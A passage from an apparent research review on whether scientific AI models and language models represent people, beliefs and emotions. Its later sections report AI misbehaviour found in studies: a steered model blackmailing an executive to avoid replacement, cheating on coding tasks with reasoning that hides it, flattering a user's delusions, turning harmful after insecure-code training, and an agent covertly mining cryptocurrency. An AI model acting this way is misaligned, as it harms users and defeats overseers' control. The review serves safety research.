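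The timing of the features is more informative about people. Their average activity peaked at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year, all of which follow the sun. A sharp weekly peak would have been a clear sign of human influence, because no astronomical cycle lasts seven days, but MacMillan and Ouellette report none. This is only weak evidence that GraphCast has not learned the working week, because they were not looking for a weekly cycle and they averaged activity over the whole globe, which could hide a rhythm confined to a few industrial regions.

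Two features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from its effects, but they caution that they have shown only a correlation. A feature that only followed the seasons would also match the ice fairly well. If MacMillan and Ouellette are right, a weather model can infer an unseen cause of its data when that cause affects the forecast enough. GraphCast might infer a large city in the same way, but it would need to represent only the city's heat and roughness, not what anyone there was trying to do.

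In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used the same autoencoder to test which features GraphCast relies on. One feature stays at the same mesh points whatever the weather and matches no known atmospheric quantity. Removing it raised the error in a standard two-day pressure forecast by 19%. Removing another feature that covers a similar area made almost no difference.

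Gu and Last also studied seven tropical cyclones that had strengthened quickly. When they returned a convection feature to its normal level for calm weather, the central pressure of the forecast storms fell by a median of 2.5 hectopascals less. The difference was 3.0 hectopascals for a feature associated with low-level rotation and below 0.1 for unrelated features that were active equally often. Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in storm intensity by a median of 51%, but only when they chose the best setting for each storm in hindsight. When they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4.

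The feature that nobody can yet explain is the more troubling result for an overseer, because GraphCast depends on it. Gu and Last labelled the other features by comparing them with eight standard weather variables, so a feature that responded to human activity would have received a weather label or none.

Studies of other models have the same limitation. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, found 975 working features in a smaller weather model called SONNY and looked for interpretable ones among those active in a small part of the map. One was strongest over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. Another peaked near Typhoon Mangkhut in September 2018. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, converted the internal states of GraphCast and two other models into weather maps at each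 stage of processing. In all three models, large-scale patterns appeared early and finer detail later. But this method can show only the variables that a model predicts, all of which are physical.

Researchers have so far found weather, geography and artefacts of the mesh inside these models, but nothing that clearly reaches even the lowest of the four grades.

### Aurora's pollution forecasts

Microsoft's Aurora is a better place to look for human activity, because one version of it forecasts air pollution. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) first trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. They then trained it further on data from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), which merges pollution measurements with a simulation of atmospheric chemistry. The finished model forecasts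 pollution up to five days ahead in 12-hour steps and matches or beats CAMS's own forecasts on 74% of targets.

Most of the pollutants Aurora predicts come partly from human activity. Nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide come largely from engines and power stations. Carbon monoxide comes from vehicles and other burning, including wildfires, and sulphur dioxide comes from coal, heavy industry and volcanoes. Aurora also predicts three sizes of airborne particle, which can be traffic soot or desert dust. Ozone forms in sunlight from other pollutants rather than being emitted directly.

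CAMS receives estimates of how much vehicles, power stations and other sources emit at different places and times. Aurora doesn't receive these changing estimates, so it has to learn the effects of human emissions from the pollution data. Since CAMS's simulation helped to produce those data, Aurora is partly learning from people's estimates of human emissions.

Bodnar and colleagues gave the pollution version of Aurora 14 extra input maps. Six encode the time of day, the day of the week and the day of the year, to help the model "better understand diurnal cycles and human behaviour". The other eight show average monthly human emissions of ammonia, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide in 2019. Even the original weather version receives the number of hours since 1 January 1970, in a form that Bodnar and colleagues say can convey the time of the week.

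The calendar is useful because Aurora forecasts nitrogen dioxide by starting from the value 24 hours earlier and learning how to adjust it. That value is a good starting point on Tuesdays, when people do much the same as on Monday, but a poor one on Saturdays and Mondays. Aurora receives only two earlier states of the atmosphere, from 12 and 24 hours before the forecast time, so it can't count the days since the last weekend. With a calendar, it only has to learn how much to add or subtract in each place on each day, rather than infer from Friday's air alone that people are about to stop commuting. A model of people's intentions would then add almost nothing, as with the commuters in the earlier worked example.

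Unusual days leave a little more for Aurora to infer. The day of the year identifies Christmas but not Easter or the Lunar New Year, whose dates change from year to year. The training data also include the COVID-19 lockdowns, which Bodnar and colleagues mention as a complication. Once a lockdown has begun, recent pollution levels are already lower, and Aurora can forecast fairly well by predicting that they will stay low, without representing a government's decision or anyone's fear of infection.

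Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, studied the internal activations of Aurora's pollution version. They reduced the activations at each level of the encoder and decoder to the three strongest patterns of variation, which accounted for about 45% to 60% of the total. Most of these patterns followed weather, coastlines and mountains. One pattern, at one level of the decoder, may resemble human activity, but they point out that it could come from the emissions maps that Aurora receives or from other geographical information. The pattern is at most a trace of human activity, and Aurora's developers may have supplied it themselves.

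Hu and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 48 layers between the encoder and decoder. Removing one feature changed the nitrogen dioxide forecast near apparent emission hotspots, but the hotspots did not consistently match large cities or known industrial regions. Removing it also changed the forecasts for the other pollutants, so they could not connect the feature to a particular process. Other features followed day and night, the movement of air between regions or, in one case, a single line of latitude.

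Aurora also reproduces atmospheric chemistry unevenly. When Hu and colleagues added five parts per billion of nitrogen oxides everywhere, predicted ozone fell in 89% of surface grid cells. A fall is chemically plausible in many places, but in some cells the predicted ozone was negative. In another forecast, the plume from a large wildfire in Spain faded towards normal levels within 24 hours, while CAMS continued to carry it north. This suggests that Aurora has learned where pollution usually comes from better than how pollution from an unusual source spreads. Since it loses a plume that was already in its input, it is unlikely to track the intentions of particular polluters.

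Hu and colleagues altered the chemistry in their experiments but kept the dates the same. Another experiment could give Aurora atmospheric data from a Wednesday labeled with a Sunday's date and see where the forecast changed. The result would show how much human routine the model has learned, though even a large change would be evidence only of a trace left by human activity.

### What satellite embeddings contain

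Satellites record human activity more directly than weather stations do, because their images show roads, roofs and fields. AlphaEarth Foundations, from Google DeepMind, combines many kinds of Earth observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a place. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) describes the embedding as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square.

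*Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) used these numbers to predict 14 social indicators in neighbourhoods of six US metropolitan areas. AlphaEarth's average R² was 0.59 for health, 0.48 for travel, 0.44 for income and 0.42 for crime. The obesity rate was easier to predict than most indicators, with an R² of 0.69.

Researchers obtain these predictions by training a second model on known answers, so the scores don't show that AlphaEarth itself represents obesity or crime. In *Earth AI* (2025), for example, Google's researchers divide the values of each of the 64 numbers within a census tract into ten ranges and count how many squares fall into each. They then train decision trees on these 640 counts to predict health statistics or disaster-risk scores, using tracts where these are known. The embedding might record that an area has small roofs, few trees and a wide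 road, and the decision trees would learn from health surveys that obesity is more common in such areas.

Comparing several embeddings on the same labels gives some idea of what each embedding contributes. For household income, AlphaEarth scored 0.44, while two other satellite models, Prithvi and Clay, scored 0.31 and 0.21. AlphaEarth's embeddings must therefore contain more information related to income or present it in a more usable form, though that information could be entirely about buildings and vegetation.

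Another test is to apply the second model in a new place. If an embedding contained a general measure of poverty, a predictor trained on it in one country should work in the next. *AEF-Econ* (2026) reviews several attempts to use AlphaEarth this way and reports that poverty maps transferred unreliably between regions of sub-Saharan Africa. AlphaEarth also did poorly at identifying slums in 12 cities. Researchers had to add the locations of places such as shops and schools to estimate population across 18 cities with usable accuracy, and they also needed extra data to classify urban land by function. With a simple linear probe, AlphaEarth does far worse on social and economic tasks than on physical ones.

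AlphaEarth counts as a physical-data model only if its training included no human prose, such as captions or descriptions of places. Its scores are therefore good evidence of what people can predict from the embeddings, but weaker evidence of what a network learns from satellite images alone.

Population and income are still only human traces, the lowest grade. A neighbourhood's income summarises the lives of thousands of people and is not the goal or policy of any of them. No finding from weather, pollution or satellite models goes beyond this grade.

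### Data that would reward an agent variable

Some newer models use data about what people do. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026) describes Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model, which summarises an area's patterns of movement, health and demography in 330 to 512 numbers. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) combines AlphaEarth embeddings with counts of visits to shops and other places in Boston, Chicago and New York. But these counts add together many people's visits, which removes most of the benefit of representing any one person.

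Suppose that 10,000 commuters leave a station each morning, and that each is equally likely to go to any of four districts, as far as an observer can tell. Knowing where one commuter works removes two bits of uncertainty about where she will go. The observer can already predict that about 2,500 commuters will go to a particular district, give or take about 43, and knowing where one of them works removes only about 0.00007 bits of uncertainty about that total. A public holiday would still change the total a great deal, because it affects everyone at once. A network trained to predict totals therefore benefits from learning shared routines but gains hardly anything from learning about individuals. Air monitors also record totals, since the fumes from thousands of cars mix before they reach the instrument.

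Tracks of individual movement would be very different from weather and Earth-observation data. A month of positions from one phone shows where its owner sleeps, works and shops. A network trained to predict the next position would do much better if it inferred where the owner was heading, and an internal quantity representing that destination would be an agent variable. Tracks of taxis, fishing boats or tagged wolves would have a similar effect, although a network would not learn about people from the wolf tracks.

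A network trained on tracks alone would gain less from learning theory of mind. The experiment with simulated pedestrians showed that habits and current routes can be enough to predict where people go, even when some of them have false beliefs. Representing beliefs would help more if the data often showed drivers heading for a bridge that had closed an hour earlier and the network also received news of the closure. It could then predict better by distinguishing drivers who knew about the closure from those who did not.

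Weather agencies already collect some tracks, because reports from ships and aircraft include their positions. ECMWF turns these reports into maps of the atmosphere, and GraphCast learns from the maps to predict the atmosphere, not the next flight. If developers instead trained a network on the raw reports to predict where the next one would come from, it could reduce its error by learning airline routes and schedules.

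## What language models carry over from human writing

In the weather record, people appear only as heat, fumes and flight paths. Representing people is much more useful to a network trained on human writing, as Andreas's toy encyclopedia showed. Researchers have looked for such representations far more often in language models than in scientific ones, and have found them there. Most of the evidence consists of test scores, which are hard to interpret. Experiments that change a model's internal activations and see how its answers change provide better evidence.

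### Recognising a belief and using it

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews the early results. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief problems, about as many as a six-year-old child. In some of these problems, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model must work out what she thinks is inside. But models that passed such tests often failed after a small change to the story, such as making the bag out of clear plastic so that the character can see the popcorn. A model that still answers "chocolate" has probably recognised a familiar puzzle without working out what she knows.

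The review traces much of the dispute over these results to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Psychologists use the mirror test to study self-recognition in animals and children. An engineer could program a robot to pass it by touching its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, but the robot would not recognise itself. Language models that score highly on published stories may be passing in a similar way.

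Newer models are less fragile. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers wrote new stories, in case the published ones had appeared in the training data, and included the kinds of change that had caused older models to fail. The reasoning models handled these changes better. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more reliably, but doubt that they have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

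A single score can also hide a large gap between recognising a belief and predicting what follows from it. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model can be asked whether she knows that the milk is sour, and whether she will pay for it or complain. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that on problems of this kind Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted her behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model leaned towards the wrong one, presumably because it predicted what somebody who knew the truth would do.

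Simple changes to the prompt repaired some of this failure. A reminder about the character's mental state raised the score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Showing the model a solved question from the same story raised it to 66.0%, but lowered the model's accuracy at judging the character's behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. All three models in the study were small, and much larger ones may not have the same gap. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) confirms that theory-of-mind scores generally rise with model size. For safety, predicting behaviour matters more than recognising a belief, because to mislead a reviewer, a model must predict what she will do once she believes something false.

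Games test this ability more directly, since a player who misjudges an opponent loses points. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), each player was an employee who chose in every round whether to work or shirk. The employer, played by a computer program, chose whether to inspect and adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 did about as well as the human players. GPT-4.1 did much worse at first, but caught up when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, which raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to the opponent's and did better than people.

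The same instruction raised the payoff of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though Gemini's predictions about the employer were worse than chance. A higher payoff therefore does not always mean that a model understands its opponent better. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and several stronger models have since replaced it, so these results probably understate what language models can now do.

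### Separating a belief from the facts

Probes can show whether a model represents a character's belief separately from what is true in the story. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, the object is no longer where Sally left it, but she believes it is still there. Researchers can train one probe on many such stories to predict whether a statement is true, and another to predict whether the character believes it. If the network represented only the facts of the story, the second probe would fail whenever the character's belief differed from those facts.

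Zhu, Zhang and Wang reported in 2024 that simple probes could recover both kinds of information. Altering the activations along the directions the probes had found substantially changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a follow-up by another group, in which probes were more accurate on larger models and on models with further training. Even Pythia-70m, with only 70 million parameters, represented the facts of a story accurately, but a model seems to need a larger network to also represent what each character believes.

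### Looking back for the answer

A probe can find a belief without showing how the model uses it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in Llama-3-70B and found similar results in two other models. The stories they gave the models follow a fixed pattern. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model then answers a question such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

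A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates them layer by layer. An operation called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Prakash and colleagues found that the model answers the question in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first", while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
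2. It copies the marks for the character and the container to the token for the drink that goes with them. The token "coffee" now carries an address, "second character, second container", along with its own mark, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token of the text, where it will produce its answer. These copies act as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the mark "second drink".
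4. That mark now acts as a pointer itself. Attention follows it to the token "coffee" and brings back the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each of the last two steps a "lookback". A model processes the story before the question, so it is useful to label information where it appears and retrieve it only when needed.

They tested this account by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In the original run, the story's first drink was beer and its second was coffee, and the right answer was "coffee". The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied the last token's activations from the other run into the original after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activations already contained the word. When they copied them from a layer between 34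 and 52, it output "beer". This answer is wrong for both stories, but it fits the account, because the copied activations held the mark "first drink", which in the original story was beer.

Another test replaced the activations at each drink's token with those from a version of the story that told the two events in the opposite order. Between layers 33 and 38, this made the model name the other character's drink. At those layers, the drink tokens carry the addresses, so exchanging the addresses makes the pointer lead to the wrong drink.

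The mechanism so far is not specific to minds and would work equally well for a text about which valve feeds which tank. A further step deals with who can see whom. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The model gives the sentence about visibility a distinct mark, and later tokens use a copy of that mark to look back and retrieve information about Carla. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence alone changed the answer only between layers 10 and 23, and copying those of the question and answer alone changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, changing the answer required copying both, as one would expect if a pointer and an address must match.

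Prakash and colleagues think that this step retrieves Carla's mark, but stories with only two characters are not enough to tell whether it does. They also studied only stories that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism may not explain its failures. Even so, these experiments are much better evidence than a test score. The experiments show that the model keeps track of who knows what by a systematic procedure, but not that people do it the same way.

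### Vectors for 171 emotions

Predicting what a character will do often requires knowing how she feels, and language models represent this too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this came to about 205,000 stories. They recorded the model's activations on each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be clear. If hₑ is the average activation over all the stories for emotion e, the vector for that emotion is

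vₑ = hₑ − (1/171) Σ hₖ,

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are stories. The researchers also removed the main directions of variation that they found in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great and that all their pain was gone after taking either 1,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol or a dangerous dose of 8,000. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, although the user sounded equally cheerful in both messages. The model has one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. Both sets work in much the same way whether the speakers are a user and an AI or two invented people.

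To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with them, much as Karvonen did with the chess network's skill vector. In one scenario, the model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering. A small push towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and in a separate test a push away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Pushes in the opposite directions reduced it to zero. (These tests used an early version of the model, because the final one recognised too often that it was in a test.)

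Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The model cheated in about 5% of runs under strong steering against "desperate" and about 70% under strong steering towards it. In one example, the steered model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so an overseer who read only the text would have missed the desperation. Steering towards "loving" made the model more likely to agree with users' delusions. When a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely listed doubts, while the steered one praised their "profound gift".

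Sofroniew and colleagues describe the model as having "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion, but do not claim that it feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that even this claims too much. They argue that human emotions help to interpret a situation and then reorganise how the mind works. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. The model, by contrast, performs the same fixed sequence of computations for each token whichever vector is active. They also point out that brain scans have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. They therefore think a reliable "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear.

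Goldenberg and Gross's criticism of the name is fair. The study found no lasting emotional state in the model, only representations that become active where they help to predict the next words. But they accept the point that matters for scientific AI, which is that the model has learned to represent emotional concepts and that these representations influence what it writes. No one has found anything similar in a protein or weather model.

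### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why an AI system's knowledge of desperate people could affect its own behaviour, and traces the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text and, in doing so, to simulate many real and fictional characters. In post-training, developers train it further to give helpful answers in conversations. On this account, post-training mainly selects and refines one of those characters, the Assistant, and users are roughly talking to a character in a story that the model is writing.

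The best evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code without telling the user, it also began to express a wish to harm people. These behaviours have little in common as tasks, but the same sort of person might do both. Writing bad code on request doesn't suggest bad character, and the broad effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

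Studies of models' activations support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one feature became more active after harmful training. The bad behaviour became more common when researchers strengthened this feature and less common when they weakened it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in several models' activations that corresponds to being an AI assistant. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

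Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the theory explains, and compare it with several rivals. One view, often illustrated as a shoggoth (a tentacled monster) wearing a smiling mask, is that the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals itself. In an intermediate view, the network has learned a simple rule for switching between characters. If developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, for example, it could learn to play a liar or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system would deceive users even though no character was lying.

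One experiment counts against the idea that the network is a pure predictor. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task that the Assistant likes and one that it dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. In one example, it gave "heads", which led to the preferred task, a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the same network usually gave each result about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant was not writing. This might mean that the network has goals of its own, or only that one character's traits have spread to others.

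The theory is also hard to refute. Language models make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the network failing to portray a competent character, as an author may accidentally give a character a false belief. This is plausible, but it would explain away almost any behaviour that did not look human. Marks, Lindsey and Olah all work at Anthropic, and Lindsey and Olah also took part in the emotion study, so the two papers are not independent.

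They would expect the theory to weaken if post-training grew much larger or moved into areas remote from human experience, such as genomic data. Language models could then acquire goal-directed behaviour without drawing on a human character, as networks that learned chess and Go only from practice did.

### What pretraining supplies

These studies suggest that most of a language model's knowledge of people comes from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues applied their vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training and found similar patterns of activity, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training did change which emotions were active just before the Assistant replied, strengthening "brooding" and "reflective" and weakening "playful" and "spiteful". Studies comparing features have also found some that exist only after post-training,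 but in one study these were fewer than 1% of the total. If de Haan and colleagues are right, training in step-by-step reasoning likewise makes models better at using an ability they already have.

Post-training has a larger effect on what models say about minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, studied three small models trained to refuse harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that such refusals depend on a single direction in the activations, which Kim and colleagues removed. The models then attributed more mind to robots, animals, the ocean and chatbots, with the ratings for chatbots rising by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also rated themselves as more conscious, but their scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly.

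The activations of Llama-3-8B fit this result. In one layer of the pretrained model, the angle between the direction for safety and the direction for attributing minds to non-human things was 97 degrees, almost a right angle. After post-training it was 122 degrees, so the model represented such attributions as somewhat unsafe. The angle between safety and theory of mind changed less, from 85 to 77 degrees, and the relationship between them did not change significantly when averaged over all layers. Removing a direction is not the same as never having trained the model to refuse, and three small models are a narrow sample. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who wants to certify that a model knows little about people, because developers can train a model to deny that it has a mind, and to doubt that other things have one, with little effect on its ability to predict what people believe.

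The source of goal-directed behaviour is harder to identify. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. If engineers run a model in a loop that keeps it working until a task is done, its agency is explicit and the source is clear. By contrast, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their AI agents had, without being asked, opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The company's security department discovered the activity.

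LawZero argues that pretraining gives models the beginnings of implicit agency. Much human writing comes from people pursuing goals, so a network that imitates it also learns what it looks like to pursue goals, including common ones such as staying alive. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful results, then strengthens this agency by moving the model away from predicting the whole range of human text and towards acting as one coherent agent. Marks and colleagues agree that the goals come from human writing, but they differ from LawZero about what to do. In their view, if the goals belong to a character, developers can try to write a better one. LawZero doubts that anyone can reliably suppress such deeply trained drives, and it proposes its own Scientist AI as the alternative.

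The evidence for LawZero's account is suggestive at best. LawZero acknowledges that most of the studies it cites detect unwanted goals without tracing them to a particular stage of training, and that several rely on contrived situations. An agent could also learn to gather resources through reinforcement learning alone, because resources help with most tasks, although its knowledge that cryptocurrency exists surely came from text. But if LawZero is right, a network that has only been pretrained already carries examples of human goals, and a scientific model built on it would inherit them even if it were never trained to hold a conversation.

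### A diet of scientific papers

One way to try to avoid most of this is to train a language model only on scientific writing, leaving out novels, diaries and online arguments. Meta came close with Galactica, released in November 2022, which it trained mainly on scientific papers, together with textbooks, encyclopedias and other reference material. Its developers tested it for social prejudice with pairs of sentences that differed mainly in which group of people they described. Galactica favoured the stereotyped sentence less often than OPT, Meta's general language model, but still did so more than half the time. It also produced less abusive text than general models. Meta withdrew the public demonstration within days, after users found that it would write convincing scientific articles in support of nonsense.

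Galactica's scores are therefore evidence that scientific text contains less prejudice and abuse than the web, but those traits are a small part of what a model can learn about people. A model could score perfectly on both tests and still be able to predict which argument would persuade a sceptical referee. The theory-of-mind experiments described above all used general language models, so they cannot show how much of that ability a model would learn from scientific papers alone.

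There are good reasons to expect a language model trained on scientific papers to learn something about minds. Every paper has authors who hold certain views, and knowing those views helps to predict which studies they will cite and how they will interpret an ambiguous result. Papers also describe false beliefs and their consequences. Chemists once thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and historians describe the experiments this belief led them to carry out. To predict the next sentence of such an account, a model has to separate what the chemists believed from what actually happened in their experiments. Emotions are probably rarer in papers than in fiction, so the model might represent grief or jealousy less richly than doubt.

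How much a model can learn about minds from scientific papers depends heavily on their subjects. A collection covering all of science would include thousands of psychology papers on how people deceive one another and when children come to understand false beliefs. It would also include computer science papers on how researchers train language models, test them for deception and find that the tests fail. Few novels contain as much material from which a model could develop situational awareness. A developer could exclude both fields, along with economics, medicine and much of biology, and keep only papers on physics and chemistry.

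Even scientific papers are written to persuade. Researchers decide which results to put first, concede small weaknesses to protect larger claims, and answer objections that nobody has yet made. MIRI's plan to extract bare facts from the medical literature and discard the papers responds to this problem, and the plan would apply to physics too. When a physicist writes that her team checked the detector twice, she is reporting a fact, but she includes it because she expects a reader to doubt her.

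## What remains of this after training on scientific data

A scientific model built on a language model starts with whatever that language model learned about beliefs, emotions and characters. It may then train on millions of proteins or cells, which do nothing to reinforce that knowledge. Whether the knowledge remains depends largely on which weights the developers allow to change. No published study seems to have measured this directly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments designed to test something else.

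### Adapters and full training

An adapter leaves the old weights alone. If W₀ is one of the language model's original weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

B and A are thin matrices that training adjusts, r is the adapter's rank (the number of columns in B and of rows in A), and α is a constant that scales the change. Switching the adapter off restores W₀ exactly. Developers sometimes release only the merged matrix W, which users can't separate into its parts. But if the original language model is public, as many are, anyone can download it.

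Training all the weights offers no such guarantee. Each update can alter weights that the model needs for English, and training on protein sequences does not penalize the model for getting worse at English. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting, and *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (2025) describes it as a significant problem when a language model's pretraining continues on chemistry.

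If a fully trained model fails a test about people, training on scientific data may have overwritten what the model knew, or it may have left the knowledge in the weights but stopped the model from using it. The test score could be the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal for safety because a little more training on text could bring unused knowledge back.

### What text contributes to protein folding

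*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) taught the chat model Qwen3-8B to fold proteins. The protein language model ESMC first converts each amino acid into a set of activations, and a small trained layer puts these into a form that Qwen can accept. Qwen's layers then process the protein twice, using the result of the first pass in the second. A final layer with only about 45,000 weights reads the position of each amino acid from Qwen's activations. The same network can then answer questions about the protein in English.

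Qwen's original weights stay frozen, and the adapters add about 700 million new ones. On a standard set of 334 proteins, RumiFold scored 0.840 for overall shape, where 1 is a perfect match. SimpleFold, a dedicated folding model with about as many trained weights, scored 0.832.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen's training on text mattered, or whether any network of that size would have done as well. They ran smaller experiments with about 2,000 training proteins and two random seeds, and scored the results on lDDT, which measures from 0 to 1 how accurately a model places nearby atoms relative to one another. After 4,000 updates with the base frozen, the pretrained Qwen scored 0.054 higher than a network trained from scratch with the same number of trainable weights, and 0.075 higher than a version of Qwen with the entries of each frozen weight matrix randomly permuted.

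The permuted version is the more informative control. Shuffling a matrix keeps its numbers but destroys their arrangement, so the pretrained model's lead can't come merely from having weights of a sensible size. Weight size was part of the reason training on Wikipedia helped the chemical models that Sieben and Zimmermann tested. The size of the lead varied between the two seeds, and Lu and colleagues treat it as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

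When Lu and colleagues trained every weight, the benefit of text pretraining was temporary. After 4,000 updates, the network that started from Qwen's weights led one that started from random weights by 0.08 to 0.09, but the lead was gone by 16,000 updates, and the pretrained network finished lower in both seeds. They conclude that text pretraining organises the weights in a way that adapters can use, but does not provide knowledge that survives when further training changes those weights.

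They also found part of that organisation. A transformer's attention has many "heads", each of which copies information between positions by its own rule. In the original Qwen, 45 heads link a word to an earlier copy of the same word. Across eight folding models, ten heads always tracked which amino acids touch, and seven of those ten were among the 45. When the researchers switched off these seven while RumiFold processed a question, its average error on the distance between two amino acids rose from 2.6 to 6.6 ångströms. Switching off seven random heads made no difference. The folding models therefore seem to reuse a general method of matching one item with another. This method would help in following the characters in a story, but it contains no information about people.

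### What text contributes to drug design

In the LOGOS project, Li and colleagues trained all the weights and got a different result. They started from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller relative of RumiFold's base, and tested how well the model designed molecules to fit a protein pocket. They scored the designs with Vina, which estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. Lower scores are better.

| Parts that kept the language model's weights | Docking score |
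|---|---|
| None | −6.91 |
| Input embeddings | −6.78 |
| Input embeddings and main body | −7.21 |
| Input embeddings, main body and output layer | −7.43 |

Keeping all the weights improved the score by 0.52. Increasing the size of the finished LOGOS model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters improved its score by only 0.12, from −7.64 to −7.76. Keeping only the input embeddings, the table that turns each symbol into activations, was slightly worse than keeping nothing. Li and colleagues infer that the benefit comes mainly from the deeper layers, which handle long-range patterns in a sequence.

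It isn't clear why the advantage lasted in LOGOS and vanished in the folding experiments. The task may be one reason, since LOGOS predicts the next symbol in a string, as a language model does, while RumiFold has to produce coordinates. The amount of training could also matter. Li and colleagues report that the networks which kept the main body learned faster and reached a lower final error. But they give a single score for each starting point and have no control with permuted weights, so some of the gain may come from the scale of the weights.

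They also varied how much ordinary text they mixed into the scientific training. More text worsened docking scores at all three model sizes, from 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. This supports their objection to English as a working language. It also gives developers a reason to start from a language model and leave human language out of its further training, which is probably the approach most likely to make a model forget what it learned about people.

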